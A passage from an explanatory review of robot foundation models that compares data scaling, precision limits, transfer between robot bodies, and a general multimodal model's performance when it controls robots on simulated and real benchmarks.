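| 5 billion | 2,500 | 53 |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 69 |
| 5 billion | 20,000 | 75 |
| 2 billion | 20,000 | 61 |
| 10 billion | 20,000 | 79 |

The breadth view predicts steady gains like these, and the robots made them in unfamiliar rooms. The biggest gain was in putting away shoes, where the success rate rose from zero without the handheld recordings to 75 per cent with all 20,000 hours of them.

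Guo and colleagues conclude that the amount of data mattered more than the size of the model, because extra data did more to reduce errors in the predicted motions. The robot trials give less support for this conclusion. Using eight times as much data raised the success rate by 22 points, or about 7 per doubling, while using a model four times as large raised it by 18 points, or 9 per doubling.

Each further gain in the success rate also takes more data than the last. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that trend continued, a success rate of 95 per cent would take about 4 million hours of recordings, and 99 per cent would take roughly 800 million hours, or about 92,000 years. This is a crude extrapolation from three points, and a bigger model or some practice at the task would change it. But it suggests that adding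 recordings alone would be a slow way to make a robot that hardly ever fails.

The researchers next tested four tasks that were missing from Xiaomi's own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer with paper and packing boxes. Each model had ten trials per task. After further training on 36 hours of demonstrations in total, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of its 40 trials. π0.5, a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16 after training on the same demonstrations. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. However, Xiaomi trained both models for the comparison and ran the trials itself, and π0.5 was more than a year old. The demonstrations also averaged nine hours per task, which is a lot for a task like loading a washing machine, since most people can learn it by watching once.

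Xiaomi also tested its model on simulated benchmarks, including RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks that each need one or more skills. The model's average success rate there was about 57 per cent, overtaking the previous leader, ABot-M0.6.

| RoboCasa365 tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (%) | ABot-M0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Several skills, task in the training data | 57.1 | 48.3 |
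| Several skills, task not in the training data | 32.1 | 7.9 |
| Average | 57.4 | 46.6 |

The two models are almost equal at single skills, but Xiaomi's is four times as successful at new combinations of them. So a model that has skills can't automatically combine them, which is what people who think generality is a different kind of ability would expect. But supporters of breadth can argue that Xiaomi's model probably got better at combining skills because of its huge and varied stock of recordings. The benchmark can't settle this because the models also differ in design.

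RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks published in 2026, is much harder for current robots. Xiaomi's model had the best average score of the ten models that Guo and colleagues list, but it scored only 20.07 and completed just 13.93 per cent of its attempts. Its success rate was 24 per cent on tasks with many steps, 19 per cent on precise ones, 7 per cent on those that require memory and 4 per cent on open-ended instructions. It did poorly on memory tasks partly because it received only the current camera images. Another model, which keeps a record of earlier images, reached 12 per cent on those tasks.

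### Unfamiliar homes and new tasks

A year earlier, Physical Intelligence ran all the experiments in *π0.5* (2025) in homes that were absent from the training data. It used mock homes for measurements that others could repeat, then three real homes for a more realistic trial. This is a much better test of breadth than a laboratory where the robot has practised, but it doesn't show whether the robot can do new tasks.

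Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, admit that earlier vision-language-action models could not do new tasks, and often struggled to follow instructions from their own training data unless developers trained them further on the task. They attribute part of the problem to how developers use varied data, because a model that simply copies a mixture of fast, slow, skilful and clumsy recordings will learn a mediocre average.

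To solve this, they label the recordings in more detail. The labels give each recording's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and any stretch where the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from failures without imitating them, because operators using it ask for a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. A separate image generator also draws what the scene should look like a few moments later. This picture can show details that an instruction leaves out, such as how to hold the handle when opening a fridge.

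Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which they had no laundry recordings. It did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts to fold one with that robot by remote control. It also put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance it had not been trained to use, while a person talked it through the steps. The developers can then train the model on this coaching so that it can do the steps alone.

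If other laboratories can repeat these results, critics can no longer say that robots only reproduce the tasks in their data. The air fryer result is weaker evidence than the T-shirt result, though, because the person worked out what to do and the robot supplied familiar movements. The results also come from Physical Intelligence's tests of its own model.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how an abstract summary of the scene will change after a given action, as LeCun recommends, instead of training it to copy movements. A person gives the robot a picture of the finished task. The robot's software generates many random sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and searches further among those that end closest to the picture. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

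The researchers trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of actions by 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed the formula

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. When Zholus and colleagues fitted this curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the two larger ones well. Their best models are already close to E, so they conclude that further progress will probably need more data, and more varied data, rather than just more parameters. Guo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a very different kind of model.

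Abilities appeared in a regular order as training computation increased. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and could do so while holding an object after 3 × 10²⁰. Steering round an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². Nobody built a separate module for any of these abilities. But larger models were not consistently better at avoiding obstacles until the researchers changed the last stage of training to train the models on longer predictions with sharper images.

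On a real robot, Zholus and colleagues also tried π0.5, which took its instructions in words.

| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67 | 5 |
| Lift an object | 50 | 0 |
| Pick up an object and place it elsewhere | 27 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, since they were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. Still, the π0.5 column is odd, because a robot that moves an object to another place more than half the time must be able to lift it. They suspect that the word "lift" rarely appeared in the data used to prepare π0.5 for this robot. If they are right, the robot could lift objects but failed to connect the unfamiliar instruction with that skill, so counting its successes by task would understate what it could physically do.

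### Transfer between robot bodies

Robots differ in their arms, grippers, cameras and motors, so data from one may be of little use to another. The Open X-Embodiment project tested this in 2023 by pooling recordings of 22 robots from 21 institutions. For laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods they had developed for their own robots. It brought no improvement for laboratories that already had plenty of data, but a much larger model did. The smaller model seems to have had too little capacity for such varied data, as with Gato.

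*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) examines the work that remains after this kind of transfer. Robots can share information about what a task involves, where to grip an object and, to some extent, how to move. Engineers still have to connect each step of a plan to something the new robot can do, calibrate its cameras, and make sure the model's commands have the intended effect. The same command to move the hand two centimetres can have a different result with a different gripper, and lifting a cup with two fingers takes a different grasp from lifting it with five.

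A success rate doesn't measure how much adaptation work came before the test. Two robots may both succeed 80 per cent of the time, one after an afternoon of adjustment and the other after three months. Domae and colleagues therefore want researchers to report that work along with the result. The same applies to π0.7's T-shirt, because people may have done other work to adapt the robot even though they had no laundry data for it.

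Three of the researchers independently sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by what they share between robots and by where most of the remaining work lies. The categories for that work ranged from connecting plans to skills, through calibration and physical contact, to stopping safely and recovering from failure. They placed none of the 21 in the last category. Domae and colleagues stress that this means safe recovery is not yet a central aim of research on these models, not that the problem has been solved. The sorting involved judgment, and all three agreed about the remaining work in only ten cases, but most of their disagreements were about whether calibration or contact was the main difficulty.

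Adding an arm to a capable model therefore involves more than connecting a new channel. The model's knowledge of cups carries over, but it still has to learn much of how that particular arm behaves when it touches one.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that robots have far too little data to repeat the success of chatbots soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, a set as large as a chatbot's would take

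100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

Goldberg does not expect it to take that long. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and his question is when. He considers several ways of getting the data faster:

- Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
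- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands. But software can't yet recover the exact movements of fingers and objects in three dimensions from a flat picture.
- Robots that already do paid work can record it. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels.

Goldberg favours the last. He would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations of how to move an arm, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots would collect data as they worked, and their makers could extend them to similar tasks. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this plan, but it addresses a real difficulty, because nobody can collect data from useful general-purpose robots before such robots exist.

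The rate of collection has already risen. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to more than 11 years. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the supplier Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year. Zholus and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Dyna Robotics that used a million hours of human and robot video, or 114 years. If that amount doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years in about a decade.

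Much of this data is not robot data in Goldberg's sense, which pairs video with the commands sent to a robot's motors. Only 7,200 hours of Xiaomi's data, about ten months' worth, came from its own robots. Goldberg objects to YouTube videos because nobody knows exactly how the hands moved, but this is much less of a problem with a handheld gripper that records its own path. Adding such recordings raised Xiaomi's success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 26 to 75 per cent, so they are evidently a useful substitute for robot data.

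The target of 100,000 years is also questionable, because it is based on how much data chatbots happened to use, and nobody has shown that a robot needs the same amount. A four-year-old can pick up socks after less than two years awake, although with a brain that evolved for the purpose. Vision-language-action models have also already learned about objects and language from the web. Nie and colleagues reply that the web doesn't teach a robot enough about contact and force, which robot data has to supply.

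Years are a poor measure of robot data, since 22 years of data from sorting parcels contain little about kitchens. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which robots got better at handling new places and objects as the number of different places and objects in training grew. Variety helped far more than extra demonstrations in the same setting. Data from a thousand homes may therefore be more useful than a much larger collection from a single warehouse.

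### The price of precision

Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much data it takes to do one thing more precisely. Most studies of robot data ask how well robots cope with new situations, but a factory robot may face the same situation all day and need to get it right to within a millimetre. In a simulation, they trained a robot arm to put a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance between the two. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

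log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is a limit that depends on the whole system. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without bound, so no amount of data would get the robot past the limit. With two cameras, c was 2.35 millimetres.

The researchers also fitted a separate curve for each clearance. If the logarithms are to base 2 (the other usual bases would give impossible success rates), these curves imply the following requirements for a 90 per cent success rate.

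| Clearance (mm) | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 3,300 |
| 7 | about 10,000 |
| 5 | about 200,000 |
| 4 | about 25 million |

The lower rows are only a rough guide because they go far beyond the training runs, which used data sets of hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. But reducing the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres multiplies the data required by about 60, and reducing it from 5 to 4 millimetres multiplies it by more than 100.

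Xu and colleagues altered one part of the system at a time, measured the limit again, and found changes that improved it when more data could not.

| System | Limit c (mm) |
|---|---|
| Original, with a fixed camera and one on the wrist | 2.35 |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 |
| With less variety in the scenes | 1.00 |

Adding the wrist camera made the robot more precise at the same task but didn't enable it to do a new one. Changing the demonstrations also helped. The original demonstrator, a computer program, hesitated and corrected itself at the edge of the hole, and succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with a clearance of 5 millimetres. Its replacement went straight in and succeeded only half the time. The researchers kept only its successful attempts, and the robot learned better from them because the movements were less ambiguous.

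The last row matters most for the relation between depth and breadth. The robot could be more precise when it had fewer sizes and angles to deal with, so at least for a fixed network learning by imitation, some added breadth reduced depth. Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the two "largely orthogonal", meaning that a system can gain one without the other. They ran the whole experiment in simulation, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data, so the exact limits may not apply to real robots.

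### Why breadth needs reliability

A household robot needs to get a long series of actions right, though it doesn't usually need to be accurate to a millimetre. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The same compounding of errors limited the dispatcher in Drexler's collection of services.

| Success per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
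|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 95%, with one retry after a failure | 98% | 95% |

Suppose a robot can do every ordinary household action 95 per cent of the time. On a list of single actions, its breadth B(p) is 1 when p is 90 per cent. On a list of twenty-step jobs, such as cooking a meal or packing for a holiday, its breadth is zero even when p is 50 per cent. The robot already knows every action, so its makers would have to make each one more reliable, and reliability is what improves most slowly with extra data.

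The bottom row shows that retrying can also solve this problem. A robot that notices each failure and tries once more completes all twenty steps 95 per cent of the time, with no improvement in its basic skill. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the failure did no lasting damage, which is true of a dropped sock but not of a dropped glass. Domae and colleagues found that none of the 21 approaches they examined made recovery its central problem. The ability to recover may come partly from scale. Zholus and colleagues observed that their larger models recovered from mistakes more reliably than their smaller ones, but they describe this as an impression of the robots' behaviour and report no measurements.

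## What a general model can do when given sensors and a robot body

If a broad system lacks only senses and means of action, connecting an existing one to cameras and a robot body should produce a capable robot. Researchers tried this in the autumn of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released that September. OpenAI has published only a summary of Astra's training data, so outsiders can't be sure how many robot recordings it included. But nobody changed Astra's weights for these robots, so its successes came from its earlier training and the information it received during the test.

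Reported success rates on one benchmark range from 16 to 82 per cent, mostly because of how the researchers set up the test.

### How Astra controls a robot

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, built a simple harness called GPT-GEAR. One round of control goes like this:

1. Astra receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the robot's state, such as the position of each hand. Some tests add depth or touch readings.
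2. It outputs numbers for each arm: a movement in metres, a rotation, and how far to open the gripper on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A conventional controller calculates the joint angles that will put the hand there and moves the arm. This part involves no learning.
4. The harness returns new images and the distance by which the hand missed its target, and Astra chooses the next movement.

If the gripper is 15 centimetres above a cup and should be 2 centimetres above it, Astra has to output a change in height of −0.13 metres, and it usually has to judge the distance from pictures. In three example tasks, its depth estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average. An error of that size may be acceptable for picking up a mug, but it is large for putting a plug in a socket.

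*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) calls this arrangement direct control. Galbot, a robotics company, also tested hybrid control, in which a learned robot model such as π0.5 proposes a sequence of movements, and Astra either lets the robot carry out the first part or substitutes its own short correction.

### Galbot's results

Galbot compared direct control, hybrid control and π0.5 alone on selected tasks from three simulated benchmarks.

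| Tasks | Attempts per method | π0.5 alone (%) | Direct (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 50 | 16 | 26 | 48 |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 50 | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| RoboCasa365, single skills | 25 | 52 | 28 | 52 |
| RoboCasa365, familiar combinations | 25 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| RoboCasa365, unfamiliar combinations | 25 | 4 | 56 | 36 |
| RoboCasa365, all | 75 | 22.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |

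For RoboDojo, Galbot took π0.5's figure from published results and chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly. Hybrid control was much better than direct control at folding clothes and building a tower, which need practised movements, but worse at sorting objects into categories. RoboLab's tasks were mainly closer to sorting, since the robot had to pick up the right object with one arm and put it somewhere. On these tasks, π0.5's proposals were often no help, and Astra had to correct them.

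The row for unfamiliar combinations, meaning tasks missing from π0.5's training, matters most here. π0.5 completed one of 25 attempts, while Astra completed 14 by itself. So a model with no training on this robot combined kitchen skills in new ways far better than one trained to use them. The figures don't support much more than that, because each row covers only five tasks. The table seems to show that combinations were easier for Astra than single skills, which would be strange if true. The overall difference between hybrid and direct control on RoboCasa365 could also easily be due to chance.

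Astra did much worse when it had to control fingers. In one set of tests, a robot hand started out holding an object and had to keep turning it to match a changing target orientation. Galbot compared Astra with small specialist models trained by reinforcement learning. With a rectangular block, neither controller dropped the object, but the specialist kept it close to the target orientation for 63.5 per cent of the time and Astra for 4.4 per cent. With a cylinder, the figures were 76.9 and 0.5 per cent. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move while others keep hold, and Astra rarely repositioned its fingers.

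Astra did no better at walking. Galbot asked it to specify the whole-body motion of a simulated humanoid, which took 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for every half second. Astra had five attempts at one obstacle course, with notes on its earlier failures and, before the last attempt, a recording of someone walking. The robot stayed upright for 30 seconds on that attempt but never reached the goal. PASSAGE, a learned system built for this task, reached it in 13 seconds.

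In Galbot's tests, Astra did better than specialist systems when it only had to choose where to go. With a single forward-facing camera, it followed written directions through unfamiliar buildings in 46 of 50 attempts (92 per cent) and found a named kind of object in 41 of 50 (82 per cent), though it took long detours when searching. None of the specialist systems with three camera views exceeded 72 per cent on the directions or 42 per cent on the search, so the model evidently mattered more than the number of cameras.

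### Why scores on RoboDojo range from 16 to 82 per cent

In October, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported much higher scores in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* They ran Astra on 12 benchmarks and found that it beat existing methods by wide margins, scoring 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo and over 95 per cent on several others. The three groups' results are consistent once they are sorted by what Astra was given to work with.

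| Study | Control | Demonstrations | Step limit | RoboDojo success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | π0.5 alone | used in training | standard | 6.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | direct | none | standard | 15.6 |
| Galbot, ten tasks | direct | none | standard | 26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | direct | yes | standard | 26.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | direct | yes | standard | 29.7 |
| Galbot, ten tasks | hybrid | used to train π0.5 | standard | 48 |
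| Cai and colleagues | hybrid | yes | standard | 54.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | direct | yes | ten times standard | 81.9 |

Under similar conditions, the groups got similar results. In Cai's tests, demonstrations roughly doubled the success of direct control. Before each test, Astra studied the recordings that specialist models train on and wrote a package of notes, reference movements and small programs, which it could consult but not change during the test. Cai and colleagues consider this fair because the specialists learn from the same recordings, but the results with demonstrations are not zero-shot.

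The largest gain came from raising the step limit, which is the number of movements a robot may make before an attempt counts as a failure. With ten times the usual limit, Astra had time to notice that it had dropped an object and try again, and it completed about three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have run out of steps. Other methods' published scores use the standard limit, so they are not directly comparable with Astra's 81.9 per cent. At the standard limit, Astra still matched or beat the best published result on most of the 12 benchmarks.

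Astra's success rate also depended on the form of its commands. It succeeded in 9.7 per cent of attempts when it had to specify joint angles, 15.6 per cent when it gave target positions for the hand, and 18.1 per cent when it used commands such as a direction and a distance. Letting it choose how many movements to request at once, up to four, raised the rate to 20 per cent. Galbot's tests of turning an object in the hand required commands for 16 or 22 finger joints, so the command format may account for some of Astra's failure there.

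Hybrid control helped only when Astra checked π0.5's proposed actions. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 pursued them unsupervised, the success rate was 5.8 per cent, slightly below that of π0.5 alone. With regular checks, it rose to 25.8 per cent. Astra had the same actuators in both cases, so the improvement came from checking the proposed actions and sometimes changing them.

Cai and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which other leading language models, which can read text and images too, completed fewer than 2 per cent of RoboDojo attempts. Giving a general model cameras and a robot is therefore not enough, and Astra's better results depended on something about Astra itself.

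### Understanding a task and carrying it out

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 164 tasks in their five benchmarks by what each requires. Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at tasks that require understanding an instruction, symbol or rule, such as completing an equation with the right block, and in 36 per cent of attempts at tasks that require precision.

| Benchmark | Understanding (%) | Precision (%) |
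|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 87 | 58 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 92 | 78 |
| RoboDojo | 31 | 16 |
| UniVTAC | 95 | 69 |
| RoboCasa GR1 | no tasks | 19 |
| All | 73 | 36 |

The totals exaggerate the gap. Nearly half of the precision attempts, and none of the others, come from RoboCasa GR1, where Astra did badly at everything. Without that benchmark, the precision score is about 51 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 37 points to 23. But Astra did worse on precision tasks in every benchmark that has both kinds, so the difference seems real.

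RoboCasa GR1 uses a humanoid with jointed hands, which gave Astra more possible movements than the grippers in the other benchmarks, but also more ways to make mistakes. Models trained on that robot scored up to 60.5 per cent, while Astra scored 19 per cent.

On memory tasks, however, Astra did better than the robot-specific model that keeps a record of earlier images. Astra completed 34 of 60 attempts (57 per cent) at the six RoboDojo tasks that Zhou and colleagues classed as needing memory, such as recognising an object that had disappeared from view. The robot-specific model reached 12 per cent on RoboDojo's memory tasks. Some of Astra's success was due to its harness, which kept all earlier observations and let the model look them up.

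### Adding depth and touch

The cleanest way to measure what a sense adds is to change only what the model can sense and keep the model and task the same. Zhou and colleagues tried this with depth. On four hard tasks, Astra succeeded in 47.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary images, 60 per cent when it also had the position and optics of the cameras, and 67.5 per cent with an exact map of the distance to every surface. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so the differences are suggestive at best.

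Touch had a clearer effect. On five tasks from UniVTAC, a benchmark of tasks that depend on contact, they made 100 attempts with each combination of inputs.

| Inputs | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14 |
| Touch readings only | 16 |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30 |
| Camera images and contact forces written as numbers | 50 |
| Camera images, pictures and numbers | 48 |

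Neither sense was much use without the other. With touch alone, the robot can detect that something is pressing on its fingers, but it still has to find the bottle. The form of the touch data also made a large difference. A picture from a touch sensor shows the response of small pressure-sensitive elements and looks unlike an ordinary photograph, whereas Astra has presumably been trained on millions of written numbers. This fits LeCun's thought experiment about the scrambled optic nerve.

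Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, went further by telling Astra what to do with the readings. The robot's soft fingertips dent when they press on something. At each step, Astra received pictures of both fingertips, a summary of where and how deeply they had dented, and the movement of small markers on them. Astra had also condensed 40 expert demonstrations of each task into written advice, such as backing off and trying a slightly different position or angle if the dent deepens but the object stops moving forward.

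In one task, Astra had to insert a tube into a hole. It succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts without a sense of touch and 99 per cent with one. Without touch, it kept pressing, pulling back and pressing again in much the same place, whereas with touch it tried different directions until the tube went in.

Astra averaged 93.8 per cent over five tasks. Despite the paper's title, Wang and colleagues describe this as comparable overall to the best models trained specifically to use touch, and better only on some tasks. But those models needed separate training for each task, while Astra's weights did not change. The tube result is the best evidence in any of these studies for the value of a new channel. Touch turned a task that Astra usually failed into one it almost always completed, which counts as extra breadth if the required level of performance is demanding. But touch should help only with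 tasks whose outcome depends on contact, and wouldn't help a robot find its way through a building.

### A body described in a file

Brooks expected a robot's knowledge of its body to come from using it. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese company Huawei gave Astra some of that knowledge in writing. Astra's task was to drive a two-armed robot across a lobby and press a lift button. In simulation, Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts from a fixed starting point, so the researchers compared how long the attempts took.

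| What Astra received besides the controls | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,025 |
| A description of the body in words | 1,160 |
| The description, with exact dimensions and joints | 580 |
| All of these, with the position of the cameras | 437 |
| A recording of an earlier success, but no description of the body | 321 |
| The recording and the full description | 289 |

Each mean comes from only three attempts, but the largest differences are clear. A verbal description of the body did not help, while exact geometry let Astra calculate suitable positions for the arm. The most useful single item was a recording of a successful attempt that matched each image with the commands and joint angles at that moment. A written summary of the same attempt was much less useful, so most of the recording's value was in details of movement that prose leaves out.

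The recording also cut the mean time by 58 to 63 per cent from new starting points up to a metre away. He and his colleagues then gave Astra the simulated robot's files when it controlled a real robot, and the mean time fell by about half. In the real lobby, the robot only had to touch the button, because the button was stiff and its light was unreliable.

Astra could evidently use a body it had learned about from a file minutes earlier, but not fluently. Even with the most help, it took nearly five minutes to press a button.

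### When the world does not wait

Simulators can stop while a model computes its next move. In Galbot's final walking attempt, 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls to Astra, and each call lasted 39.86 seconds on average. The calls therefore took

250 × 39.86 ≈ 9,965 seconds,

or about 2 hours and 46 minutes. Dividing by 30 gives 332, so control ran about 330 times slower than real time. A person who began to trip would be on the floor long before the next instruction arrived. PASSAGE needed about 0.08 seconds to plan each movement.

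The delay is smaller for arms but still severe. RoboDojo's standard step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, while Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. Even on long tabletop tasks that it nearly always completed, each attempt took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, which Cai estimates cost roughly a dollar. Without the pause, the tenfold step limit would be much harder to use, because more of the scene could change during a longer attempt.

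Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat that runs in real time and asked Astra to do chores in it without demonstrations. While watching an egg fry, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. In another episode, the robot opened the fridge to put away milk, turned to some fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. A faster model would have saved the egg, but the fridge stayed open because the robot lost track of what it had done.

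Real robots don't allow a pause either. Cai and colleagues connected Astra to eight robot set-ups, including single arms, wheeled machines and a humanoid, with no demonstrations and usually a one-hour limit. Astra picked up rigid objects and put them down in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts on one arm, found its way to an object in 9 of 23 on one wheeled robot, and inserted a plug in none of 11. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their real-robot trials, where Astra succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts overall.

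Two incidents show how much a single sense or means of action can matter. A one-armed robot failed to put a flower in a vase because its wrist camera pointed down the stem and did not show the opening. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. Nobody had shown it this trick, and robot demonstrations rarely include it because human operators can look for themselves. In the other incident, a robot hand had no direct feedback about the load on its fingers, and they strained during repeated grasps until the hand reached 62 °C and the attempt had to stop.

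Hands also needed more human help than arms. One pair of jointed hands failed to grasp anything in three attempts, then succeeded in three out of three once a person had written the basic grasping movements.

### Using a frozen model without the long wait

Astra is slow mainly because it reasons at length before each movement. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Galbot researchers, tried to use a large model's knowledge without this reasoning. They froze the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with 552 billion parameters, and trained only a separate action module, on robot demonstrations. The general model's first 20 layers process the camera images and the instruction once, turning them into a long list of numbers. The remaining 20 layers, which would normally help it write a reply, never run. The action module uses the list and the robot's state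 to produce a chunk of motion, much as Xiaomi's model does.

A chunk took 216 milliseconds on four powerful processors, compared with 115 for a version built on a 2-billion-parameter model. The large model has 276 times as many parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only a fraction of those parameters for each token.

On a real two-armed robot, ScaleVLA plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, and the 2-billion-parameter version did so in 4 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 17. The smaller version was already fairly reliable at reaching for the plug and grasping it, so the gain came in aligning and inserting it. On one set of simulated tasks, ScaleVLA scored 87.8 per cent after 10 demonstrations of each task, while a 2-billion-parameter version scored 85.6 per cent after 50.

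Yu and colleagues also tested the models on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings without retraining.

| Frozen model | Parameters (billions) | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 91.2 | 29.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 | 93.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 93.6 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 96.1 | 45.1 |

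ScaleVLA scored 45.1 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, well above the 31.3 per cent of the best smaller model. This doesn't show that a bigger general model makes a more adaptable robot, because size wasn't the only difference. The largest model comes from the DeepSeek family, which has its own design and training data, and the comparison includes no smaller DeepSeek model. Within the Qwen family, the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on LIBERO-PRO than the 2-billion one, and lower than the 2-billion Cosmos model too. It did better than both when objects changed but much worse when the surroundings changed. On the familiar LIBERO tasks, though, bigger models did better in both families.

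The experiment shows that a general model can contain knowledge useful for movement, because an action module trained on the same demonstrations did better with one frozen model than with another. Training several sizes of one model family on the same data would show how much of that knowledge comes from scale.

### What each of the four views can claim

People who think narrow systems lack only breadth can cite the results with the tube and the hole, where adding a sense and changing nothing else more than tripled the success rate of a model that nobody had retrained to use it. They can also cite the model that operated eight robot set-ups and navigated buildings with one set of weights. But other language models with image input achieved almost nothing on RoboDojo, which counts against the simplest version of this view. The best reply for people who hold it is that Astra had acquired more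 skill from broader or better training before anyone connected it to a robot. If so, extra senses and means of action help only a system that is already broad.

Astra's use of its notes matters most to those who see generality as a different kind of ability. On four humanoid tasks, studying demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent with no change to its weights. This looks more like learning than like gaining a sensor or a skill. But the learning did not transfer well. On RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, where Astra had to rely on notes from other kinds of task, it did worse than on any other group. In the simulated flat, it kept pushing an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed.

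The failures were in walking, handling objects with fingers and judging contact. These are skills that animals evolved long ago, and Brooks and Moravec expected them to be the hardest. General training did not supply them. In Galbot's hybrid tests on RoboDojo, π0.5 provided 86 per cent of the executed motion steps. But Astra could already reason when researchers gave it a body, and it was soon picking things up reliably. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that adding a body to a finished mind comes too late, though it is still consistent with the narrower claim that fluent movement has to be learned by moving.

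LeCun and others who deny that any intelligence is general can cite the small reinforcement-learning models that easily beat Astra at turning a block. They can add that Astra and a specialist together often beat either alone, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. The RoboLab results are harder for them to explain, because there the generalist did slightly better without the specialist's help.

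These studies can't decide between the four views because Astra differs from its rivals in too many ways at once. A better experiment would start with two models of the same design and size, trained on the same data, including the same robot recordings. One would receive the recordings throughout its training and the other only at the end. Researchers would then test both, with and without touch, on unfamiliar tasks in a simulator that doesn't pause, and count the attempts each needs to reach a fixed success rate. The views predict different results:

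- If only channels are missing, touch and a faster connection to the motors should close most of the gap with specialists at once, and the order of training should hardly matter.
- If learning is a separate ability, both models should still need many attempts after they gain the extra channels, and a change in how they learn should help more.
- If intelligence has to grow from sensing and acting, the model with early robot experience should need fewer attempts, including on tasks that involve no robot.
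- If no intelligence is general, improvement with fingers should cost something elsewhere, and a set of specialists with the same total budget should stay ahead.

The simulated flat that Cai and colleagues built already has a running clock and provides no demonstrations. So far they have reported only a few episodes from it, all with Astra.

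## Whether broad systems can learn tasks unlike any they were trained on

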